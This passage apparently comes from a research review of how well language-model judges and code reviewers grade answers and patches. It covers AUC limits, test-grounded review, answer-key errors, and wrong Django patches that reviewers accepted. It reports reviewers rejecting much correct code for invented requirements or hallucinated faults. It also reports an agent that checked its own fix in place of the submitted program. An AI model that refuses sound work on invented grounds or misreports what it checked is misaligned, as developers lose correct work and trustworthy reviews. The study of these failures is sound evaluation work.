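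Within a single question, every pair is a tie, so this judge's AUC falls to 0.5. When Chen and colleagues applied the within-question correction to a real judge on factual questions, its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

### Recording a judge's scores without using them

Chen and colleagues experimented with an AI agent, Claude Haiku, that followed written instructions. A program called SkillOpt proposed revisions to the instructions and kept only those that raised the agent's score on questions with known answers. The researchers tested whether an LLM judge could replace the answer key.

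The judge graded the agent's answers, but every decision was still based on the answer key. If decisions had depended on the judge's grades, those grades would have affected which instructions were kept, and therefore which answers the judge graded later. An early version of the test showed the judge only the letter of each multiple-choice answer. Even a capable judge would have looked useless under those conditions, so the final version also included the option's text and the agent's reasoning.

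To measure competence, the researchers had each judge answer the questions itself and counted missing answers as wrong. The table compares the measured AUC with the highest value the formula allows. The formula's value is a maximum because shared mistakes and random noise in the scores both reduce a useful judge's AUC.

| Questions | Judge | Possible answers | Competence | Highest predicted AUC | Measured AUC |
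|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research math | Claude Sonnet | 5 | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual | Claude Sonnet | Free text | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual | Claude Haiku | Free text | 63% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science | Claude Sonnet | 4 | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science | Claude Haiku | 4 | 54% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Sonnet did little better than guessing on the math questions and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Haiku was the more competent judge on factual questions but had the lower AUC, possibly because it was grading its own answers.

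Haiku exceeded the formula's maximum on the science questions. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agent answered each science question only once, so the researchers could not remove the effect of question difficulty. Haiku may also have understood some questions better after reading the agent's reasoning. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the formula hard to refute because they could account for almost any result above the maximum.

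Four judges from other companies showed a similar pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 on math and 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions. On the factual questions, two of them had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.77, also above their maximum of about 0.67, though these figures include the effect of difficulty. On graduate science, three small models scored 26% to 42%, above the 25% expected from guessing, but their AUCs were only 0.47 to 0.55. A judge probably needs to score well above guessing to be useful.

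Published benchmark scores can exaggerate competence. Sonnet was right on 84% of the science questions it answered, but on only 63% of all the questions. On newer questions of similar difficulty, which it was less likely to have seen in training, it scored 55%.

### Letting the judge decide

In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues used the judge's scores to decide which revisions to keep, and used the answer key only to check the outcome. A judge passed the offline test if its AUC was reliably above 0.5. In the next table, a false acceptance means keeping a revision that made the agent worse.

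| Questions | Who or what decided | Offline AUC | False acceptance | False rejection | Agent's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | | 0% | 0% | 0.908 |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.74 | 0% | 44% | 0.825 |
| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.62 | 33% | 33% | 0.842 |
| Factual | Random choice | | 33% | 50% | 0.875 |
| Math | Answer key | | 0% | 0% | 0.363 |
| Math | Judge that failed | 0.43 | 50% | 50% | 0.238 |
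| Math | Random choice | | 25% | 25% | 0.350 |

The offline test predicted what kind of mistakes the judges made. The judge that passed the test never accepted a harmful revision, while both judges that failed it did. On math, the failing judge left the agent with a lower score than random choice did.

The test did not predict the final scores on factual questions. The agent did worst under the judge that had passed, even though that judge accepted no harmful revisions. Chance may explain much of this, because each method ran only three times on factual questions and twice on math. The experiment supports using the offline test to rule out bad judges, but it gives little reason to expect a passing judge to improve results.

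### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

The main objection is that people often check work they could not have done themselves. Chen and colleagues accept this and limit their model to questions with a single correct answer, graded without a rubric or other evidence. They point out that a judge can sometimes reject an answer because its units are wrong, or because one step of a proof fails.

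How much this helps depends on the task. Lu and colleagues measured how much more often accepted answers were correct than answers in general, and found larger gains for Sudoku, logic problems and math than for factual questions. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but checking an answer about a country's capital requires knowing the capital.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that grading is limited by solving. Three models wrote solutions to difficult math problems and then checked their own steps. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

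In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges, and found that the link between the two abilities depends on the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, better solvers were not noticeably better judges. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On hard problems, even strong solvers had limited judging ability. Stronger solvers' mistakes were also harder to detect, so a judge that works well today may miss more bugs after a team upgrades its coding agent.

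Code has features of both kinds of task. A single input that produces the wrong result proves that a program has a bug, and finding such an input can be easier than writing the program. But confirming that there are no bugs requires knowing everything the program should do.

Code reviewers also make different mistakes from the judge in the formula. With free-text answers, that judge would almost never accept a wrong answer and would reject every correct one that didn't match its own. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 instead accepted many wrong patches and rejected few correct ones. It may have looked for faults in each patch and accepted it if it found none, rather than comparing the patch with its own solution.

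### Giving code reviewers the test results

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether older or smaller models can review the work of a stronger coding agent. "Groundability" means whether an independent check can settle the point in dispute. The main set is 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix issues in ten Python projects. Official tests, hidden from the agent and the reviewers, marked 101 of them as defective. In 76 of these, the agent had left out something the issue required.

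In one example, Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false for a certain setting. The agent added a test and a check that the value was in the list (True, False). Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check lets 1 through, even though the code looks right. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, accepted the patch in all five votes when it was given only the changed code. When it was also told that an official test had failed, it rejected the patch all five times.

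Guo and colleagues used 32 attempts to choose how to present the evidence and kept the other 122 for the final comparison. In one condition, reviewers saw organized but unchecked notes on the changed code, the requirements and possible omissions. In the other, they also saw the official test results. Reviewers could answer "uncertain", which counts here as neither an acceptance nor a rejection.

| Reviewer | Notes: recall | Notes: false rejection | Notes: J | Test results: recall | Test results: false rejection | Test results: J |
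|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | −0.05 | 98% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 0.03 | 96% | 9% | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | −0.01 | 91% | 47% | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 0.09 | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 0.07 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

With notes alone, every reviewer rejected correct patches almost as often as defective ones, or more often. Larger models were not consistently better, and going from five votes to eleven changed the share of correct decisions by only one to three points on average.

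The official tests also supplied the labels, so a reviewer that saw the test results had effectively seen the answer. The near-perfect results in the right half of the table therefore show that most of these models can follow a clear test result, but not that they can judge code. Guo and colleagues present these results as an upper limit, since a team reviewing new code has no such tests.

Qwen 2.5 72B still rejected 47% of the correct patches. In a follow-up, Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its mistaken rejections and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. Typically, the model wrote that the official tests had failed, then quoted a line showing that they had passed. When a test settles the matter, having a program act on the result directly is safer than having a model interpret it.

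### What a generated test can show

A team without official tests can have a language model write some. Guo and colleagues built a review system that does this in four steps:

1. If the agent changed no code, the system rejects the attempt.
2. If an automatic analysis finds an error that the patch caused, such as an undefined name, the system rejects the patch.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a test based on the issue and the patch. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the original code because the requested behavior is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, rejecting the patch if the test fails and accepting it if the test passes.
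4. Llama 3.1 8B reviews whatever remains and may answer "uncertain".

For example, one Django issue was about giving uploaded files consistent access permissions. The generated test saved a temporary file and checked that its permission code was 644. The original code produced 600, so the test failed and the system kept it. The test passed on the patched code, and the system correctly accepted the patch.

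The system performed poorly. On 121 of the 122 reserved attempts, it rejected 76% of the defective patches but also 66% of the correct ones. It was wrong in 33% of the cases it decided, while rejecting every patch would have been wrong in 26%, because 89 of the 121 were defective.

The main problem was a shortage of usable tests. The first three steps settled only 36 cases, leaving Llama to review the other 85. Llama's reviews accounted for 19 of the 21 correct patches that the system rejected. In earlier trials, rerunning failed tests in more faithful copies of the projects' environments did not help, because the tests themselves were faulty.

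When a generated test failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time, but when the test passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time. One reason is that a single valid failure proves something is wrong, while a pass shows only that the patch handles the behavior tested. In another Django case, a patch passed a generated test that covered one of the required changes, but it failed the official tests because it had missed others.

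A failing test can be wrong too. One generated test checked for more than the issue required and failed even on the project's official fix. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a related distinction between producing a test that runs and justifying its expected result.

Like any precision figures, the 82% and 30% depend on the mix of patches. About 74% of the patches were defective, so rejecting patches at random would have been right about 74% of the time, and accepting them at random about 26%. The published counts suggest about 11 failing tests, 9 of them on defective patches, and 10 passing tests, 3 of them on correct patches. If so, the tests failed on 9 of 16 defective patches and 2 of 5 correct ones.

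With these rates, if only a tenth of incoming patches were defective, about 14% of failing tests would indicate a real defect, and about 93% of passing tests would indicate a correct patch. Five correct patches are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows why a team shouldn't expect 82% precision on its own code. A failing test is still more useful to a developer than a passing one, because it gives them a specific case to examine.

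A reviewer that can run code may still not find the right test. The Claude reviewers that Shen and colleagues studied could run code, yet they accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. Some test results also add little. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) ran the examples given in each program's requirements and showed reviewers the results, which lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points. These examples cover cases that the requirements already spell out, so a pass does little to settle a reviewer's doubt about an unusual input.

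## How often judges reject correct code, and whether the answer keys are right

Several studies have found that LLM judges reject a large share of correct programs, sometimes more than half. An error rate that high would make a judge unusable for deciding which code to accept. But some of these rejections may be right, because the reference labels can be wrong. If a program labeled correct has a bug that its tests miss, the benchmark counts an error when a judge rejects it. Researchers therefore disagree about how many of the measured errors come from the judges and how many from the answer keys.

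### Early judges and human-written code

In 2025, Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge Java and Python functions from CoderEval, a set of coding problems with tests. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, still rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones.

The judges underrated code written by people. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, although all of them passed their tests. The paper contrasts this with model-written code, which the judges tended to overrate. The contrast is partly due to the data, because every human-written function was correct and a judge could only err by rejecting it. Many of the model-written functions were wrong, so a judge could also err by accepting them.

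The researchers read 15 mistaken rejections from each model to find out why judges rejected correct code. In 33% of them the judge had hallucinated, for example by criticizing a statement that was not in the function. In another 19% it had misunderstood the code. In a few cases the tests were wrong and the judge was right to reject the code. There would probably have been more of these cases if the researchers had not first dropped 86 of the benchmark's 460 problems, 59 because the reference solution failed its own tests and 27 because a function that did nothing useful passed the tests.

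One of their experiments is evidence against the judges regardless of how good the tests are, because it checks only whether the judges' verdicts are consistent. They took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for instance by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

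### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen paired each requirement with a correct program and a buggy one so they could measure both error rates on the same tasks. The tasks are short Python problems from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewed the programs under three prompts. The first prompt called only for a verdict, and the second for a verdict and an explanation. The third called for a verdict and, if the model rejected the program, an explanation and a corrected version.

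Averaged over models and benchmarks, the false rejection rate rose from 41.9% with the first prompt to 60.7% with the third, while the false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The increase in false rejections varied widely. On HumanEval, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 26% to 73% for GPT-4o, but only from 26% to 34% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Jin and Chen concluded that the longer prompts lead models to find faults that do not exist. They sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code and found that 48% claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14% added a requirement, 13% claimed a mistake in a boundary case, and 12% misread the requirement. Jin and Chen assumed that every rejected program was correct, so they would have counted an explanation that identified a real boundary bug among the 13%. They acknowledge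 that reference solutions may not match their requirements, but they don't measure how often.

The researchers also built a filter that runs the original program and the model's fix on the same tests. It overturns a rejection if the two programs behave the same way or if only the fix fails. The filter cut the average false rejection rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, which seemed to confirm that most of the rejections were groundless.

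### Tests that never ran

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the study with six newer models from six vendors: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Farrag reused the original study's programs, prompts and filter, and found a mistake while checking them. Each MBPP test defined a function containing three assertions, which compare a program's output with the expected value, but nothing called that function. The verification step therefore passed every program that loaded, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, all the buggy programs failed, and so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct ones.

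A program counted as correct because it was the benchmark's reference solution, not because of this step. But if the step had worked, it would have exposed some of the bad labels. The filter also relied on the same tests.

MBPP's 533 pairs cover only 91 requirements, so each reference solution appears about six times. Because of this repetition, eight solutions that failed stronger tests were counted as correct 46 times. Of the 528 distinct programs labeled buggy, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told reviewers to ignore. Correcting the indentation left 28 programs with no known fault, so a reviewer that followed the instructions and accepted them was marked wrong.

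Farrag then ran the programs against the strongest public tests available and removed those whose results did not match their labels. After adding Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, Farrag had an audited set of 424 correct and 612 buggy programs.

Even these labels were often wrong. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference solution returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The solution passed the audit because none of its tests covered this input.

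To find more such cases, Farrag examined all 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one reviewer had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt, looking for valid inputs on which they fail. This search and earlier checks showed that 77 of the 135 were defective. For another 29, the requirement was too vague to determine whether the program was correct. The search found no defect in 23, and the remaining six kept an earlier classification. In 29 of the 39 defective programs that this search newly confirmed, a rejecting reviewer had named the actual defect, so the reviewers had not just been lucky.

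The filter's results also suggest that some programs labeled "correct" are wrong. In 82 cases, the filter found a generated input on which a reviewer's fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases. Of those 64, the requirement supported the fix's output in 57 and the "correct" program's output in two.

### From 60.7% to 5.9%

The next table follows the average false rejection rate from the original study to the corrected labels.

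| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, same programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Newer models are the obvious explanation for the fall from 60.7% to 20.3%, although the system prompt and sampling settings also changed. The labels cannot explain it, because both rows use the same programs and answer key.

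The next step, to 16.0%, understates the audit's effect because the audited set includes the Java programs, which reviewers rejected more often than the Python ones. The scoring also differs slightly. On the three Python benchmarks alone, weighted equally, the audit and the removal of duplicates lowered the explain-and-fix rate from 20.3% to 14.1%.

The last step removes the programs that counterexamples had shown to be defective. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, the six reviewers had rejected audited programs labeled "correct" 406 times. After the removal, only about 120 of these rejections still counted as false, so roughly 70% of the apparent false alarms had been correct verdicts.

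The switch to newer models accounts for 40 of the 55 percentage points by which the false rejection rate fell. In proportional terms, the switch and the remaining changes had about equal effects, since the switch cut the rate to a third and the other changes cut what was left to a bit less than a third. Nobody has scored the original models on the corrected labels, but a rough lower limit can be calculated. If a fifth of the programs were defective and the original models rejected all of them, they would still have falsely rejected (60.7 − 20) ÷ 80, or about 51%, of the rest. Most of the older judges' false rejections were therefore real mistakes, while most of the newer judges' apparent false rejections came from errors in the answer key.

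Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate by 18.8 percentage points in the original study, but by only 5.4 points on the audited labels and 2.2 on the adjudicated ones. The relative increase was similar each time, at roughly 40 to 60%.

The 5.9% figure is uncertain because it depends on treating a program as defective even if it fails only at a numeric limit, such as when a number grows too large for Java's integer type. Counting the 29 such programs as correct would raise the rate to 8.7%. Some developers would surely prefer to count them as correct, since the requirements rarely mention these limits.

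The search also concentrated on programs that reviewers had rejected. Defects in programs that every reviewer accepted mostly went unnoticed, and accepting those programs still counts as correct, so the measured false rejection rate is slightly too low. If 30 of the remaining programs had undetected defects, the rate would rise from 5.9% to about 6.5%. The effect on false acceptance would be more serious, because each of those programs would contain a bug that all six reviewers had missed.

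### Low rejection rates on a flawed answer key

A reviewer that caught every known defect in the audited set would have rejected 79 of the 424 "correct" programs, or 19%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected only 3.8% of them under the explain-and-fix prompt, or about 16 programs. Even if all 16 were defective, Opus must have accepted at least 63 of the 79 defective programs, or at least 34 of 50 if defects at numeric limits are left out. On the audited labels, Opus's low rejection rate looks excellent and Claude Haiku 5.5's rate of 18.6% looks much worse, although many of Haiku's rejections may have been correct.

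The six main reviewers accepted under 1% of the bugs that the benchmark makers planted, but the published counts imply that they accepted defective reference solutions about 40% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because the search found most of these defects by following up on rejections. Defects in reference solutions are likely to be subtler than planted bugs, because the solutions look right to the people who write and reuse them.

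### Errors in other answer keys

Audits of other benchmarks of short programs have found similar problems. *CodeAssay* (2026) describes attempts to break the benchmark's own reference solutions and tests before release. An audit of 138 tasks found seven reference solutions that failed or contradicted their own tests, 28 tests that required behavior the description did not mention, and 59 sets of tests that passed a wrong solution. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports that an audit of a benchmark of scientific programs found defects including wrong expected answers, tolerances too tight for correct code to meet, and instructions that contradicted themselves.

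Weak tests inflate the measured rate of false rejection, because a bad program can pass them and be labeled "correct", and a judge that rejects it is then counted as wrong. If a test instead checks for behavior the task never stated, a reasonable program can fail, and a judge that accepts the program appears to have missed a bug.

In a small pilot study in *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) found that the same group of LLM reviewers had false alarm rates about 40 percentage points apart on MBPP and HumanEval. Hidden defects in MBPP's reference solutions could explain the gap, but Kadaboina points out that a prompt that happened to suit one benchmark better could also explain it.

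A study with stronger tests found less support for the reviewers' objections. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had models review new solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems that had passed the extended tests. GPT-5.6 Terra objected to 16% of these programs at least once in eight readings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 3.3%. Dong then ran 20 of the programs they objected to, along with the reference solutions, on inputs mentioned in the objections. The outputs differed, supporting the objection, for only two of the 11 programs that could be checked. The objections to the other nine gave no usable input. However, this comparison would miss any defect that a program shares with the reference solution, and Farrag had found many defects in reference solutions.

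Judges sometimes reject correct code because the prompt misstates the task. In a second experiment by Dong, GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the model objected to 69% of the correct programs, in some cases because one step did not solve the entire problem. When the prompt named the step as the task, the model objected to 36%. The share of defective programs it caught also fell, from 88% to 73%, so the new wording made the model more lenient as well as clarifying the task.

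Dong argues that researchers should read every objection to a supposedly clean item before counting the objection as the model's mistake. In a test with reports of scientific results, the model flagged 12 of 74 items labeled clean, and eight of those flags identified real errors that the researcher had made while preparing the items.

### What developers get for the extra false alarms

The explain-and-fix prompt causes some additional false rejections, but it also gives the developer an explanation and a proposed fix to check. When Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, model judges found that 99.5% of the reviewers' explanations identified the planted bug. The proposed fix passed the task's tests in 93% of these reviews, and in 85% of those with the strongest tests.

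Fixes to correct programs were riskier. Under the audited labels, 17.5% of these fixes failed the tests or did not run. The share rose to 29% (35 of 121) once the defective programs were removed. A developer who applies a reviewer's fix to working code without testing it therefore has a considerable chance of breaking the code.

The next table gives Farrag's estimate of what a team would receive per 100 submissions if 10 of them were buggy.

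| Per 100 submissions | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Explanations that identify the bug | | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | | 9.2 |

The richer prompt adds two false alarms and yields about nine usable fixes. That seems worthwhile for a developer who reads the review, but an automatic gate that uses only the verdict doesn't benefit from the fixes. With the audited labels, the increase would be 4.9 false alarms instead of two, so a team that relied on the uncorrected answer key might reject a prompt that is worth using.

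Even at the lower figure, about 35% of the rejections under the explain-and-fix prompt would be of correct code. The estimate also rests on the optimistic assumption that a team's bugs are as easy to spot as planted ones. If the team's bugs were more like the defects in the reference solutions, the reviewers would catch about six in ten.

Showing reviewers the results of the requirement's own examples reduced false rejection by 1.5 points, but on the adjudicated labels the drop shrank to 0.4 points, and a drop that small could be due to chance. On programs with the audited label "correct", the results changed 96 rejections to acceptances and 57 acceptances to rejections.

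Farrag also gave the HumanEval programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with permission to run Python. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs and rejected 26 of the 143 labeled correct (18%). The agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and then ran only the fix. A successful run shows that the fix works on the inputs tested, but not that the original program was broken. Running the original on those inputs would have been a better test.

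### Hardware reviewers and the order of the answer

Newer models still differ widely in how much correct code they reject. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers on 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Most of the bugs are real mistakes by code-writing models. Each reviewer saw one module with its specification and could not run anything. The table shows results for six of the 12 reviewers under two prompts. The first prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, and the second asked the model to trace the circuit's behavior before giving a verdict.

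| Reviewer | Verdict first: correct rejected | Verdict first: buggy accepted | Reason first: correct rejected | Reason first: buggy accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 28.9% | 36.0% |
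| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 19.3% | 8.8% |

When the models gave their verdict first, they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and every model except Llama accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. Together, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances.

The answer key had errors here too, but they explain little of the over-rejection. Before the final analysis, Mahmud removed six pairs in which the "buggy" module was logically sound and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. These six pairs accounted for half of all apparent false acceptances. Among the modules labeled correct, one contradicted its specification, and all 12 models correctly rejected it. Those 12 verdicts make up only 4% of the 325 rejections.

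Many of the other rejections rested on demonstrable mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, rejected a multiplier with near-certainty on the mistaken grounds that Verilog would cut a shifted number to four bits, when the language's rules extend it to eight. Other models invented requirements about timing or resets, or objected to legal syntax. The best reviewers also accepted nearly all the reference modules and still caught nearly all the bugs, which suggests that the reference modules are correct. This evidence is not conclusive, since good reviewers can miss subtle defects in a reference solution, and some models may have seen these modules in training. Mahmud did not search for counterexamples as widely as Farrag did.

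The effect of the prompt suggests that Jin and Chen's result may come from the order of the answer. Their explain-and-fix prompt asked for the verdict first, so a model that does not reason before answering had to give its verdict before working through the code. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1, Mahmud tested the order of the answer separately from the instruction to trace the circuit. Asking for the tracing after the verdict left false rejection at 61%. Moving a short reason ahead of the verdict lowered it to 33%, and doing both lowered it to 19%. Asking for an explanation may therefore help if the model writes it before the verdict, but do harm if it only has to justify a rejection already given.

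The change made GPT-4.1 more lenient, raising its false acceptance rate by seven points, but it also raised the model's separation (J) from 0.39 to 0.72. Models that already reasoned at length gained little, which may be one reason Farrag's newer reviewers reacted less to the explain-and-fix prompt. Asking the same model several times did not help.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The existing studies leave open how the older judges would have scored on a correct answer key and how many defects remain in the programs that reviewers accepted. A better study would do four things:

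1. Score the original five models on Farrag's corrected labels, using their saved answers or new ones. The difference from 60.7% would measure the effect of the labels on those models directly.
2. Search a random sample of accepted programs for defects as thoroughly as the rejected ones, with people who do not know the verdicts.
3. Require each rejection to state an input and the output that the requirement demands, then run the submitted program on that input.
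4. Have people decide whether the requirement allows the input, and report the cases it leaves open separately. Rules for numeric limits should be fixed before anyone sees the verdicts.

If the original models still rejected about half of the programs that are correct under the corrected labels, the judges' errors would explain most of the original result. If accepted programs were defective nearly as often as rejected ones, a bad answer key would explain even the newer reviewers' correct rejections better than skill would. This second outcome is unlikely because Farrag found that reviewers usually named the real defect.

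The third step is the most useful for a team that has no answer key. If the program handles the stated input correctly, the developer can dismiss the objection. This step would not resolve every case, because the written requirement did not determine the right answer for 29 of the 135 programs Farrag examined. In such cases, a team would have to decide what it wanted the program to do.

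## How often judges accept wrong code

The six reviewers that Farrag tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort, accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs. Shen and colleagues gave the same model, at the same effort setting, 55 faulty patches for Django, and it accepted 28 (51%). Their best reviewer accepted 45%, even though all of their reviewers could run the code and Farrag's mostly could not.

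A team might let an LLM reviewer approve routine changes if it misses one bug in a hundred, but should not if it misses half of them. The two studies chose their bugs differently, showed the reviewers different amounts of code and labeled that code differently. Each difference could explain part of the gap between their results.

### Patches that pass a project's own tests

Shen and colleagues drew their patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues in open-source Python projects. A coding agent gets credit for an issue if its patch passes the project's tests, including those that came with the official fix. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so they had no reason to anticipate the mistakes that dozens of other attempts might contain.

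Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such mistakes by having GPT-5 strengthen the tests in two stages:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the official fix and the existing tests. It loosens any test that depends too closely on how the official fix works, then adds tests for relevant lines that no test has reached.
2. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the official fix that still pass the original tests, and language models vote on whether each version behaves like the official fix. If a version behaves differently but passes the new tests as well, GPT-5 writes a test that catches it. If a version behaves the same but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

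The stronger tests rejected 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041, from 30 leading agents). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47% to faulty logic and 35% to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. An incomplete fix is hard to spot because every line in it may be right, and Guo and colleagues point out that a patch can look plausible when the reader can't see the case it omits.

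In one Django issue, for example, the official fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program, because the setting that carries it can hold only text. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion. They passed the original test, which used the password "secret", but failed a stronger test that used a password of another type, such as a number.

Tests based on one official fix can also reject good alternatives. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 issues and corrected the tests for 53 of them, because those tests enforced details of the official fix. Excluding these 53 issues would lower the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

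### Three models at three effort levels

Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review each of 90 Django patches at low, medium and high effort, for 810 reviews in all. The effort setting influences how much a model reasons and how many commands it runs before answering. The researchers prompted the models to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. The models could mention style or speed, but not reject a patch for either.

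| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (preregistered) | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (exploratory) | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
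| Haiku 5.5 (exploratory) | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

The Opus results are the strongest evidence because the researchers preregistered their predictions and analysis plan before the main reviews began. They correctly predicted that high effort would accept fewer wrong patches than low effort. High effort caught 13 wrong patches that low effort accepted, while low effort caught one that high effort accepted. They also predicted that medium effort would be at most 15 percentage points worse than high. The measured difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 11, so this prediction held too. Their third prediction was that medium effort would cost at least 30% less than high, but it cost only 20% less.

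The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory because the researchers never registered their written plan for these models and replaced its hypotheses after collecting the data. Haiku did clearly better at high effort than at low effort, while Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models were much cheaper at medium effort than at high effort but accepted six or seven more wrong patches. Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong patches, two fewer than Opus at medium effort, for about a twelfth of the price. The sample is too small to show that they are equally accurate.

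Whenever a model skipped its reasoning step, it approved the patch, and Opus accepted six wrong patches this way at low effort. Skipped reasoning doesn't explain the wrong approvals at high effort, where Opus reasoned in all 90 reviews and typically ran tests twice. Repeating the high-effort reviews would probably not have caught many more wrong patches, because Opus reached its original verdict again in all 20 that the researchers repeated.

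Opus also seems to have memorized many of the official fixes during training. The researchers showed it only the text of 67 issues and asked it to write the fixes. For 38 of them, it reproduced every changed line that was not already in the issue. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully memorized, compared with 31% for issues whose fix it had only partly memorized. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, but the issues with fully memorized fixes could also be harder to review.

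### Whether the 55 patches are really wrong

The sample originally had 60 wrong and 30 correct patches. After collecting the verdicts, the researchers rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules. Language models applied the rules, each of the three authors checked 30 patches, and the first author decided on every proposed change. Eleven labels changed:

- Seven wrong patches became correct because the failing test checked a detail that the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message.
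- One wrong patch became correct because the test itself was broken.
- Three correct patches became wrong because the researchers found an input that the official fix handles and the patch does not.

These label changes made the reviewers look better. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of wrong patches and rejected 17% of correct ones. Under the revised labels, those rates were 45% and 6%. Correcting labels after seeing the verdicts can bias the results in the reviewers' favor. The researchers reduced this risk by setting the rules before rescoring and by checking every label, including those the reviewer had agreed with. The three preregistered predictions had the same outcomes under both sets of labels.

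A larger problem is that some failing tests may check behavior the issue doesn't require. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the 55 wrong patches by whether the issue requires the tested behavior. It classified the behavior as required for only 6 patches and as not required for 32. The next table shows how many patches in each group the reviewers accepted at high effort.

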